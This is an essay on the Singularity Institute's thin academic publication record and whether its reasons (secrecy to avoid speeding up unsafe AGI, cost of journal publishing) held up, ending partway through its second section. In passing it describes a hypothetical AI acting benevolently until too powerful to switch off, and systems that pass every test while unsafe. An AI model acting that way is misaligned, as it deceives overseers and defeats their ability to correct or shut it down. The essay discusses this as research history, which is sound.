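# Why the Singularity Institute Published Little in Academic Venues: Its Stated Reasons and Whether They Hold Up

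## The Singularity Institute and its publication record

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. It opened in 2000 and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. Over its first ten years, its staff and volunteers wrote long reports, many blog posts, a few book chapters and some conference papers, but published no articles in academic journals. By 2011, some of its own supporters were asking why, since it presented itself as a research organisation. The staff gave reasons, but people disagreed about whether they were the real ones.

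### The institute and its people

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then twenty, founded the institute in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The purpose they gave on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so they initially planned to build such an AI as well as study it. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and from 2006 to 2012 it ran a public conference called the Singularity Summit. At the end of 2012 a separate organisation, Singularity University, took over the Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations (MIRI, 2013).

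The institute's worry goes back to I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they might soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Later writers called it the Singularity, which gave the institute its original name. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained why it might end badly. People need energy and materials to survive, and a capable enough AI could take these for some other goal without being hostile to them. It might also act benevolently until it was too powerful to switch off.

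Two guesses in that paper bear on publishing. The first is that powerful AI is mainly a software problem that new insight, rather than faster chips, would solve. The second is that an AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence before anyone could put safety measures in place. If both are right, a single good idea about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could matter a great deal once public.

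The institute's remedy was Friendly AI, its term for AI with benevolent motives that stay stable while the system improves itself. It also used the term for the research into building such AI. Stability is the demanding part, because an AI might have to make a million successive changes to its own code without any of them being catastrophic. Yudkowsky and his co-authors thought this possible in principle, because an agent usually has reason to protect the goals it already has. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. The difficulty then is picking, from the enormous range of possible minds, one that wants the right things to begin with, and human values are too complicated for a programmer to reduce to a short list of rules.

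Yudkowsky did most of the early writing. In February 2009 he also started LessWrong, the community blog where most of the institute's ideas appeared, along with most of the quarrel over its papers. Michael Vassar became president that same month and served until 2012. He mostly networked and spread the institute's message, and late in 2011 he gave up his salary to start a medical company. Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon were the researchers who dealt most with academics. Shulman was a volunteer and visiting fellow at the institute for some time before it hired him in 2011.

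Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived last, is an unusual source because he argued both sides within a year. In March 2011, before he started work at the institute, he wrote *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, a long LessWrong post that urged it to publish in journals and explained how to get into them. (SIAI was the usual abbreviation for the institute.) He became an intern in April, a researcher at the end of the summer and executive director in November. By December, he had changed his mind about journals after learning why the institute did not push harder to publish in them, as he told supporters in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*.

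### How the venues differ

Much of the dispute turns on what counts as a publication, and the word covers very different things.

Journal articles take the longest to publish. An author may submit an article to only one journal at a time. The editor can reject it immediately or send it out for peer review, in which other specialists assess it before the journal decides whether to accept it. Reviewers often ask for changes, sometimes over several rounds, and an accepted article may then wait until an issue has room. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, measured the time from submission to publication for 2,700 papers in 135 journals. The average ranged from nine months in chemistry to eighteen in business and economics. These averages exclude any time a paper had already spent at journals that rejected it.

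Conferences vary more in how strictly they review papers. The leading computer science conferences take full papers of several thousand words, send each to three to five reviewers and reject a large share of them. Computer scientists often treat a paper there as the final version of the work. Other conferences ask for much less. The institute's researchers presented their first conference papers in 2009 at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP) in Barcelona. The call for papers, titled *ECAP 2008* (2008) online although it was for the 2009 meeting, asked for an extended abstract of about 1,000 words, with decisions due three weeks after the deadline. This kind of review does screen submissions, but far less strictly than a journal's.

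The editors of an edited volume typically invite the chapters and decide how strictly to review them, while a respected press lends the book its standing. Publication can also take longer than at any journal. A draft of Yudkowsky's chapter "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" was public in April 2002, and the book came out in 2007. He wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2005, and they were published in 2008. An author can still share a chapter before and after publication, though. Yudkowsky put copies of both *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapters on the institute's website and told a mailing list that one of them was now the standard introduction to Friendly AI.

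A preprint is a paper that its author posts online before, or without, publishing it in an academic venue. Moderators at arXiv, a large preprint server, check that a submission is on topic and has the form of scholarly work, but nobody referees it. Posting a preprint does not usually rule out journal publication. Physicists and economists routinely do both, which spares readers most of the delay while the paper still goes through review. Reports on an institute's own site and blog posts get no outside check before they appear, though commenters may scrutinize a blog post afterward.

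Outside computer science, the committees that hire and promote academics generally rank journal articles above conference papers. An organisation with no interest in tenure can ignore those committees, but it may still care about readers and donors who rank publications the same way.

### The record to 2013

The counts below come from the publication list on MIRI's website. They are split at March 2011, when Muehlhauser wrote his post.

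| Type of venue | To March 2011 | April 2011 to end of 2013 | First or best-known items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published reports | 7 | about 20 | *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) |
| Chapters in edited volumes | 3 | 3 | "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (2007), two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) |
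| Conference papers | 9 | 5 | four in 2009, among them "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions"; five in 2010 |
| Preprints on arXiv | 1 | 1 | Peter de Blanc on expected utility (2009) |
| Journal articles | 0 | 4 | three in 2012, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*; one in *Topoi* (2013) |

The list was compiled later and has some gaps. For example, it omits a set of guidelines on Friendly AI that the institute published in 2001. It also includes work by visiting fellows and outside associates who were never on the payroll. The smaller numbers could be off by one or two, but the zero for journals is probably right, because Muehlhauser arrived at the same figure at the time.

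Until 2009 this was one man's output. The list has five items from 2001 to 2008, and Yudkowsky is the sole author of all of them. Then the conference papers begin, and Yudkowsky wrote none of the nine. Shulman or Salamon had a hand in eight. They were also trying to bring in other people: Shulman, in *Singularity Call For Papers*, encouraged LessWrong readers in 2010 to submit to that year's ECAP, offered to discuss their drafts and mentioned that the institute might pay for travel. His argument was that good papers would help to make the field legitimate, and so reduce the risk. (Bad ones, he added, could do the reverse.)

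Muehlhauser was right when he wrote in March 2011 that the institute had "no publications in established peer-reviewed journals", and right that this was odd for a ten-year-old research institute. His statement leaves out the three chapters and nine conference papers. He knew that journal articles and conference papers were different, since he remarked in the same post that many donors can tell a conference paper from an article in a mainstream journal. But a reader could still have wrongly concluded that the institute had published nothing in any academic venue.

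Muehlhauser's own later count shows how much the total depends on the definition. *Three new papers on AI risk* (2012) lists five peer-reviewed publications for 2000 to 2011: Yudkowsky's three chapters and two papers from a conference on AGI in the summer of 2011. Muehlhauser left out the nine conference papers of 2009 and 2010 without saying why. He may have thought that review of a short abstract did not qualify, which would be defensible. By his count the institute had three publications at March 2011, compared with twelve if every academic venue counts and none if only journals do.

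Leaving out earlier conference papers affected what the institute could tell its supporters. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than in all past years combined. Muehlhauser's figures were eight for 2012 and five for all earlier years. Including the conference papers would have raised the earlier total to fourteen.

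The institute's staff also contributed less to the first journal articles than the table suggests. Shulman wrote one of the three from 2012 with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. Kaj Sotala, who joined the staff only late that year, wrote the other two, one of them with a co-author. Two research associates, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, wrote the *Topoi* article. Staff did not begin writing regularly for journals until some time after 2013.

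### Staff, money and the reasons given

How much the institute could be expected to publish depends partly on its budget. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and some of his colleagues. Murray and his colleagues estimated that the institute spent around $500,000 a year. Over the previous year it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. Both sides agreed to publish these figures as rough estimates.

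The institute had four full-time employees. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000, a total of about $226,000. The fellows programme cost roughly $15,000 a month. It housed and fed people who came to work with the institute for a few months, and it also supported Murray and two researchers, de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, who each got $1,500 a month plus room and board. The institute had little room for financial trouble. In November 2009 it had discovered that a former contractor had reportedly stolen $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts.

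Vassar and Willey ran the organisation, and Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. That left Salamon as the only full-time employee whose main job was to get the institute's ideas into academic venues. She shared this task with Shulman, while de Blanc and Rayhawk prepared work for the 2011 AGI conference. In March 2011, Yudkowsky similarly commented on Muehlhauser's post that only he and Shulman, of those at the institute, could write the kind of journal papers Muehlhauser wanted, and that he was busy with a book. By December, Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", with the thinking already done but no one free to write them up.

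A group this small could not have matched a university department's output, but it could probably have managed a journal article or two in ten years, since its people wrote book-length reports in the same period. Lack of staff therefore explains a short publication list better than an empty one. The staff gave three main reasons for publishing little. First, publishing insights into general intelligence could help others build unsafe AGI (the danger reason). Second, they thought publishing in journals took too much time and effort for the readers and benefits it brought, and that academic approval was the wrong goal anyway (the effort reason). Third, they thought finding and training able people had to come before writing papers (the recruiting reason). Critics replied that these reasons had not guided the institute's choices and were excuses its staff gave afterward.

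## The first reason: published insights could speed up dangerous AI

The danger reason is specifically about insight into how general intelligence works. Yudkowsky explained it in January 2010, while answering LessWrong readers' questions on video. One reader asked whether he was after an actual design for a Friendly AI or only an idealised theory of one. He said he wanted the design, but he thought that reaching it required theory, and that whoever worked out the theory would have to keep it within a small group.

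### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky was talking off the cuff and did not number his premises, but his reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Nobody can build a safe AGI without a precise theory of general intelligence.
2. Much of that theory would help anyone build an AGI, safe or not.
3. An unsafe AGI is easier to build than a safe one.
4. So if the theory becomes public, someone will probably build an unsafe AGI before anyone finishes a safe one.
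5. So people who make progress on the theory should keep it among themselves.

Builders would need a precise theory because an AI might make a million or so changes to its own code. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Showing by testing that the error rate is low enough would take millions of trials, so the builders have to understand why the design works. Yudkowsky also thought that understanding was the main thing AI builders lacked. He believed other people pictured a computing grid the size of a country, or a new Manhattan Project, because they didn't understand the problem and so imagined throwing something huge at it. If he was right, publishing the theory would give careless builders what they most needed.

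The claim that one theory serves both kinds of builder is the weakest of the five. A theory of Friendly AI has to cover what goals the AI should have, how it keeps them while it changes itself, and how it reasons and plans well enough to achieve anything. A careless builder needs only the reasoning and planning. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, for example, which he put online in 2004, proposes that an AI take its goals from what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This doesn't help a builder who doesn't care about the goals. He also posted his timeless decision theory, an account of how a rational agent should choose. That theory is harder to classify, because a better way of choosing might improve any agent.

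Unsafe AGI looks easier to build than safe AGI almost by definition, because a safe AGI must meet every requirement of an AGI plus others. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave a reason to doubt even this. Programmers generally judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they wanted. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, for instance, counted as clever when it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Making a system capable and making it do what people want might therefore be largely the same job.

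Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, made a similar point to Yudkowsky in an October 2013 conversation about strategy that MIRI (2013) recorded. He thought a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would be unfriendly, but also wouldn't function. Yudkowsky replied that the trouble comes when circumstances change. Ten thousand successes in simulation don't guarantee success in the real world, because the real world is not another draw from the same distribution. In his view, a system could pass every test and still be unsafe.

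The argument also assumes that some readers would believe the theory and could turn it into a program. In the 2010 answers, Yudkowsky said the most likely builders of unfriendly AGI were commercial groups such as startups and hedge funds, followed by academic researchers and then the military. These people can read a blog as easily as a journal, so the argument, if sound, is a reason not to make the theory public anywhere.

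### When withholding would be right

Someone could accept all of this and still publish, because other people may extend the safety work and critics may find mistakes in it. The sensible rule is to withhold a result if the expected harm from faster unsafe AGI is greater than the expected gain from those benefits. In symbols, the rule is to withhold when *p* × *h* > *g*, where *p* is the chance that the result is correct and would help others build AGI, *h* is the rise in the probability of catastrophe if it would, and *g* is the expected fall in that probability from the added safety work and criticism.

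Here is an example with invented numbers. The researchers think there is a 10% chance that their result would help others build AGI, and that in this case publishing it would raise the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The expected harm is 0.2 points. They also think there is a 30% chance that readers would correct or extend the safety work in a way that lowers the probability by 1 point, so the expected gain is 0.3 points. They should publish, as they should whenever the chance of helping others build AGI is below 15%. If they were twice as confident in the result, at 20%, the expected harm would be 0.4 points and they should withhold it.

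The decision to withhold results depends heavily on how good the researchers think their work is, and secrecy makes that judgment worse. A group that overrates its results will withhold too many of them, and will never hear from readers who could have pointed out that the results were wrong or already known.

The size of *h* depends on how soon someone else would have found the same thing. In discussions of scientific secrecy, some LessWrong readers argued that a few silent researchers can hardly delay a field of many thousands. That seems right for discoveries that many groups are close to. The institute, however, thought that almost nobody else was working on the theory it cared about. If so, a leak would matter more if someone picked the idea up, but it would also be less likely that anyone would.

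Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that he had never had much hope of going to an AGI project thirty years on, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. Karnofsky argued similarly in 2012 that a programmer willing to unleash a powerful AI in a race for power would not slow down to use a theory of friendliness. If careless people will take whatever makes an AI more capable and ignore the rest, publishing does less good than one might hope.

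Outside criticism is a different matter, since it helps the careful builders. Karnofsky quoted a worry of Wei Dai's, a LessWrong contributor, that someone would prove an AI design safe and the proof would then turn out to be wrong, or would rest on a bad definition of safety. Cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of practice. Wei Dai's own case suggests that openness had already done the institute some good. When a reader asked Yudkowsky in 2010 who had made interesting progress on Friendly AI without working under the institute, his answer was Wei Dai, who had discussed decision theory with him in public. (Karnofsky did not think criticism would be enough. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the safety argument, because nobody would have tested it by experiment.)

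Scientists have sometimes thought it right to withhold their results. The *Physics Today* article *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists tried in the spring of 1939 to restrict knowledge of nuclear chain reactions because they foresaw the weapons that might follow. Physicists' self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete. So keeping a dangerous result quiet is not inherently suspicious. But those physicists were studying an effect that other laboratories could measure, and they had to persuade their colleagues that the danger was real, whereas the institute's staff had to persuade only themselves.

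### What the staff thought too dangerous to share

Yudkowsky's 2010 account is about the theory of general intelligence, and he did not argue in it against academic publishing in general. In the same set of answers, he said the institute hoped to make a push to publish some work in academia. Vassar and Salamon would be in charge, and people who could write papers at a reasonable pace might come and help. He thought academic papers could attract funding and make intelligent people consider working on AI, though he worried that too many such people would only add noise.

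The staff made a similar distinction in their February 2011 interview with GiveWell. Karnofsky told Murray and his colleagues that he saw few impressive achievements, and gave patents, publications and commercially viable innovations as examples. The institute's publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. He argued that people with rare insight ought to be able to turn it into something outsiders could recognise, and that trying to do so would hold them accountable to something besides their own intuitions, though he didn't claim that the mission required such achievements.

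The staff accepted the challenge as far as papers went, and described their push into traditional academic journals as one way they were testing themselves. They attributed the thin record partly to changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare, which they thought could have succeeded, but he dropped it after deciding it was the wrong problem.

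They mentioned danger only when discussing patents and commercial products. They said that the institute's mission was to see that a friendly AI was built before an unfriendly one, and that spreading knowledge generally useful for building AGI "could therefore be dangerous".

Karnofsky had just complained about the lack of publications, so if fear of spreading dangerous knowledge had kept the institute out of journals, this was an obvious moment for the staff to say so. Instead, they said they were trying to get in. The interview is limited evidence, because the text comes from Karnofsky's notes, which Murray and Willey corrected, and Karnofsky did not name Yudkowsky, who did most of the theoretical work, among the participants. Still, it is hard to read the interview as an argument that journal articles would be dangerous.

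Worrying about patents but not papers is also a little odd, because an ordinary patent has to explain how an invention works and so would reveal about as much as a paper on the same insight. The staff's position makes sense only if they expected the papers to contain different material, which they probably did. A paper on arms control between countries racing to build AI, such as the one Shulman had presented in 2009, is not much help to anyone trying to build AI.

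Muehlhauser's comparison with a virus, ten months later, was even narrower in scope. He made it in December 2011, in his video answers to questions from LessWrong users. One user had asked what the institute would do about its lack of rigour. Muehlhauser first took this as a question about journals and gave four reasons for not trying harder to publish in them, none of which was danger. The user actually wanted a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI, within fifteen years, comparable in quality to the standard works on computation and information theory.

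Muehlhauser said he would love to see a rigorous Friendly AI textbook, and he agreed that research would have to increase for anyone to write it. But he thought the book should not explain how to build highly dangerous AI. If a scientist created an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people, he said, most of us wouldn't want the instructions published where terrorists or hawkish governments could use them.

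The comparison is fair in principle, since few people think all knowledge should be public, but it doesn't show that the institute's ideas were comparably dangerous. Scientists can establish the effects of a known pathogen before anyone follows instructions for making it. Nobody had built the kind of machine the institute was studying, and no one could yet say whether its ideas would help to build one.

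### Karnofsky's test of harmless products

Karnofsky did not accept the answer about patents and products. He told the staff that if the institute really had unique insight into AGI, it should be able to produce innovations along the way in harmless areas, such as speech recognition and language translation. Such products, he said, would bring in money and prestige and test whether the insight was real. He doubted that the risks outweighed these benefits. The staff replied that they broadly disagreed but were still discussing it among themselves and might change their minds.

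He tried the same argument in May 2011 on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor to the institute. Tallinn replied that he cared about the final result, not by-products (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, an exchange the two edited together). He compared AI risk to a terminal disease, saying nobody would insist that a cure, or something discovered on the way to it, should also be useful for something else. He added that a commercial AGI startup could reasonably sell products as it went, and that the world needed different kinds of research teams.

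When Karnofsky repeated the objection in his 2012 post, Muehlhauser replied for the institute that the staff had thought many times about commercial innovations, but that most would be large distractions from the core mission. He did not mention danger, which had been the institute's answer to the same objection in 2011. Both reasons could be true, and the 2011 answer came from a different speaker, but danger can't have been Muehlhauser's main concern if he left it out.

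This objection holds only up to a point. Yudkowsky's plan in 2010 was to start with a precise but impractical theory, perhaps one that no real computer could run, and make it practical later. Someone could make real progress on such a theory for years without being able to build a better speech recogniser. The absence of products is therefore weak evidence that the institute had no insight.

But this defence weakens the case for secrecy. If the theory was too far from practice to improve a speech recogniser, it probably wouldn't have helped a careless group build an AGI soon either. There could be exceptions, such as an idea that is useless until computers are fast enough and then suddenly becomes decisive. But such an idea would have a fairly low *p* in the example above, and the staff would need to explain why *p* was high enough to justify secrecy.

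A company can also sell a product, such as speech recognition software, while keeping its code private. This reveals much less than a patent does, although the product's success may encourage competitors to look for the method. The staff's worry about spreading general knowledge therefore applied more strongly to patents than to products, but the interview notes treat the two together.

### The secret work with Herreshoff

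The best evidence that the institute did withhold something concerns Yudkowsky's work with Marcello Herreshoff, his main collaborator on Friendly AI. In the 2010 answers, Yudkowsky said that they would sit down with notebooks, and one would propose an idea and the other would look for flaws in it. They worked like this for two or three hours, had lunch, and worked for another two or three. Yudkowsky then needed the whole next day to recover.

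Yudkowsky and his collaborators had a decent run of research sessions in 2009, after he stopped posting regularly on LessWrong. They took something he had suspected would be a problem and stated precisely and formally what they wanted to do and why the obvious way of doing it failed. They also found a workaround, which he called a hack because it lacked some of the properties a real solution would need. He said that most of the real progress from these sessions was in things he would rather not talk about, with timeless decision theory as the main exception.

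In that answer, the person who did the work said directly that he was withholding it, more than a year before Muehlhauser's post about journals. He did not say there why he preferred not to talk. The natural explanation is that he thought talking would be dangerous, given what he had said a few questions earlier about keeping the theory within a small group.

Muehlhauser's remark of June 2012 is harder to interpret. He made it on LessWrong while arguing, against a critic of academic papers, that the institute should write them. One of his reasons was that papers would show it could do serious research. He wrote that most people would not be convinced if the institute said that Yudkowsky had done some work with Herreshoff that it could never tell them about, and that it had also written some blog posts that month. He was imitating what the institute might say to an outsider, so "never" may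 be an exaggeration for effect. He didn't describe the work or say what made it secret.

Some of the pair's work did come out a year later. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied how an agent could approve building a successor much like itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The research had been refined at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, with help from Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano.

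The difficulty they wrote about comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it must prove in *T* that any action the successor proves safe in *T* really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, for any statement *P*, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* already proves *P*. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, because it would then prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor must build one with a still weaker system, and eventually the system is too weak to be useful.

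This sounds a lot like the problem Yudkowsky described in 2010, with its precise account of why the obvious approach fails. It may be the same work, although the paper's announcement doesn't say so. Muehlhauser is less likely to have had this problem in mind in June 2012. Six months earlier, he had publicly listed agents that edit their own source code among the problems he wanted mathematicians to work on, and had pointed people to Yudkowsky's talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit. He was either referring to something else that remained secret or speaking loosely.

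Comments on *Tiling Agents* show how hard it is to tell a safety result from a dangerous one. One reader remarked that the problem could equally be described as that of an agent planning ahead and predicting its own behaviour. That made it look like a problem in making AI more capable, and the reader wondered whether inviting more people to work on it was a good idea. Another replied that evolution had produced humans without solving it, since people don't need to predict themselves with extreme reliability, and that an AGI project that didn't care about safety could probably ignore it too. A third expected that any kind of AI would require solving most of the problems MIRI was working on, and thought other researchers would solve them as a side effect of more fundamental work.

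These people had followed the research closely, and they disagreed about whether it would help a careless AI developer. But they could at least debate the question, because they could read the paper.

### AI that did not need the theory

Later AI development provides some evidence about whether the theory was dangerous. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks. Developers set up a network with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training program changes those values step by step so that the network gets better at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Further training rewards it for useful answers and completed work. Developers didn't have to write down rules for thinking or have a precise theory of general intelligence, and they still only partly understand how the finished networks work.

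In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser had thought something like this likely. He said the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from a system designed for safety from the start. A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. If he was right, careless builders could reach AGI more easily without the institute's theory, and publishing it would have helped them less than Yudkowsky feared in 2010.

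If this was a mistake, it was a common one. Karnofsky doubted nearly everything else in the institute's picture, but in his emails to Tallinn he too supposed that someone would have to understand and formalise general intelligence before a program could write better AGI code than people could. Otherwise, he asked, how could anyone tell the program which changes to its code were improvements? He found it hard to imagine a machine learning general intelligence by trial and error, since it would seem to need a perfect simulation of the whole world to practise in. Neither man discussed training on enormous quantities of human writing, which turned out to be a substitute for such a simulation. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined their phone call and was more doubtful. He wondered whether research at companies like Google and Facebook would change people's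 idea of intelligent systems, and whether the institute's concepts would apply at all to what happened.

The published part of the theory has moved slowly. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returned to the tiling problem twelve years after the original paper. According to the paper, Löb's theorem had caused serious obstacles for agents that rely on proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that these obstacles don't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents preserve their properties. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected value. These results are a long way from a recipe for AGI, and in the meantime other people built very capable systems by training neural networks.

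So the tiling work seems to have been safe to publish, but other published insights might still speed up dangerous AI. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that other companies adopted and that underlies most of today's language models. They first presented it as a system for translating between languages, one of the two areas Karnofsky had suggested as harmless. The institute's staff had a point when they said that a useful product might involve knowledge with much wider uses, but they lacked evidence that their own insights were of this kind.

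The transformer's abilities also became clear only with large amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky and his co-authors guessed in 2010 that powerful AI would depend mainly on new insights rather than faster chips, which now looks at best half right. If a good idea needs a huge, expensive computer, fewer people can misuse it, and a small group that publishes is less likely to help a lone defector take over the world.

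The 2010 judgment was not foolish. Neural networks had not yet had their great successes, and a group unsure which route would lead to AGI had some reason to be careful with all of them. But the evidence suggests that the staff should have put a lower value on *p* than secrecy required, at least for the mathematical work that later came out. It also lowers *g*, because a theory that has little to do with how people build AI can do little to make their AI safer, just as it can do little harm if published. Karnofsky predicted in 2012 that the institute's theory would most likely prove irrelevant. He has been mostly right so far about the formal theory, although the broader worry that a capable AI might pursue goals its makers never intended has become a large field of research.

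### Judging work that nobody has seen

This reasoning works only for what the institute published. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's unpublished work from 2009 might have been a real advance that would have helped people build AGI, a clever mistake, or a few promising pages that led nowhere. Outsiders would have seen no paper in any of these cases, so the lack of one is poor evidence about whether the institute had dangerous results.

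The institute could have helped outsiders tell these cases apart by showing the work in confidence to specialists with no stake in it, who could have reported whether it was sound without revealing its contents. Tallinn's support falls short of this because he vouched for the staff rather than for any particular result. Drawing on his long experience as a programmer, he described them as very intelligent and immersed in the right problems, but he also told Karnofsky that his knowledge of their research output was limited.

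The institute could also release old work once the danger has passed, as governments do with military secrets. If AI has developed differently from how Yudkowsky expected, whatever he and Herreshoff withheld in 2009 may now be harmless, and readers could judge whether it had been worth withholding. MIRI has mostly become more secretive instead, and in 2018 it made nondisclosure the default for its new research.

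## The second reason: journals were slow, and academic approval was the wrong goal

Danger can't explain why harmless papers stayed out of journals. For these, the staff gave a second reason, which contains two arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that a small group has better uses for the time it takes to get an article into a journal. The second is that people who set out to win academic approval are pursuing the wrong goal, and their research will suffer for it. A fast, free and undemanding journal would address the first argument but not the second.

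### Muehlhauser's case about cost

Muehlhauser made most of the argument that journal publishing took too many resources. He had urged the institute to write for journals in March 2011, but on 10 April he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a list of four short points. Online articles, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have had more attention and influence than journal articles. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise. Authors had to get past reviewers' biases and dislike of novelty. It was easier to work with established academics, as Shulman was doing, and influence what they wrote. When a reader asked whether a fuller post would follow, Muehlhauser said he probably wouldn't take the time.

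Muehlhauser expanded on the list in December, in his video answers to supporters. He kept the points about readers and reviewers and gave more detail about the work involved. He said that after writing up the core ideas, an author still has to spend "dozens and dozens and dozens of hours" on tweaking, time that could otherwise go to new safety strategies or working papers. He left out the point about collaboration and added one about delay, which he put at four months to two years.

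He still wanted some journal articles. He thought a working paper was sometimes worth developing into one, if the effort and delay weren't too great, and he was happy when other people wrote them, because prestige draws attention to overlooked topics. But he thought the institute should publish mostly blog posts and working papers.

Even if Muehlhauser was right about where people read these papers, that alone isn't a reason to avoid journals. An author who posts a draft online and then submits it keeps the online readers and may gain others. A commenter on the April list noted that Bostrom's preprints presumably went on to be published. The decision therefore still depends on whether the journal version is worth the extra work.

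Money was probably a small part of that extra burden. Another commenter checked the journals Muehlhauser had recommended in March and found that most charged readers. Authors generally paid only if they wanted their papers to be free for everyone, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* seemed to charge neither readers nor authors.

Muehlhauser gave no examples of reviewers rejecting the institute's work because it sounded weird. They might well have done so, but he had listed four journals that regularly published on machine ethics, the academic field closest to Friendly AI. A commenter also pointed out that most journals hide the author's name and affiliation from reviewers. This would have helped people without degrees or university posts, though reviewers could still have found their thesis strange.

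The remaining explanation is staff time, which was a real constraint. Suppose "dozens and dozens and dozens" means 100 hours, and that an author also needs 100 hours to read the relevant literature. One article would then take 200 hours, about a tenth of a working year, on top of the thinking and the first write-up. At Salamon's salary of $36,000, this is roughly $3,600. One person would need three or four years to turn all the 30 to 40 papers that Muehlhauser said were waiting into journal articles, and he had good reason not to want that, but two of them would take only ten weeks. These figures are guesses, but they would have to be several times too low for staff time to explain why a ten-year-old institute had no journal articles.

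### What a journal would have required

Muehlhauser's March post, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, gives a better idea of the work involved than either of his later lists. He imagined that it was 2004 and he was helping Yudkowsky prepare *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for a journal. Yudkowsky had not written the paper for a journal, so Muehlhauser was explaining what would have to change rather than criticising the paper.

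He and Yudkowsky would first have to say which field the paper belonged to. In 2004 researchers called the design of ethical AI "artificial morality", "computational ethics" or "Friendly AI", and hadn't yet settled on "machine ethics". Only about two dozen works existed, so the two of them could have cited the literature fairly quickly and picked one of its terms.

Revising the vocabulary would take longer. Yudkowsky introduced the word "volition" with an example in which you want a diamond that is in one of two boxes. You guess box A, but the diamond is in box B. You will choose box A, although in a sense you want box B, and Yudkowsky called this your volition. Muehlhauser thought the new term was unnecessary because philosophers already had a precise literature on informed desires, meaning what a person would want if they knew all the facts. They would say that you want the diamond as an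 end and box A only as a means, and that you are mistaken about the means. A journal's reviewers would expect a paper to use one of the established versions of this idea and cite the people who developed it.

Muehlhauser's main criticism was that Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" both for correcting a mistake about means, as when you learn where the diamond is, and for changing the ends themselves. Yudkowsky's proposal refers to what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", and a different upbringing could change what someone values even if it taught them no new facts about how to get it. Someone who likes solitude might have come to prefer company. A smaller change would be to replace Yudkowsky's "spread" and "muddle" with the terms philosophers use, uncertainty and inconsistency.

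Yudkowsky's claim that human wishes are complicated would also need citations from the neuroscience of pleasure and desire, not just an appeal to readers' intuitions. The authors would send a good third draft to the philosophers whose work they discussed, wait a month or two for comments, and revise. Muehlhauser thought that an author could learn the right style only by reading hundreds of articles, and he called searching the literature a "godawful slog". Even in this post, he acknowledged that the institute's researchers had worked faster because they hadn't had to read hundreds of mostly useless papers.

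Some of these changes are only translation, and an author in a hurry could reasonably resent them. But separating the two kinds of extrapolation affects whether the proposal is a good one. Few people would object to an AI that corrected their factual mistakes before acting for them, but many more might object to one that acted on values they don't have but would have had after a different life. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful and said he had left it out because the paper didn't go far enough into how to implement the idea. Muehlhauser had tried to read the paper several times and given up, partly because it didn't make this distinction.

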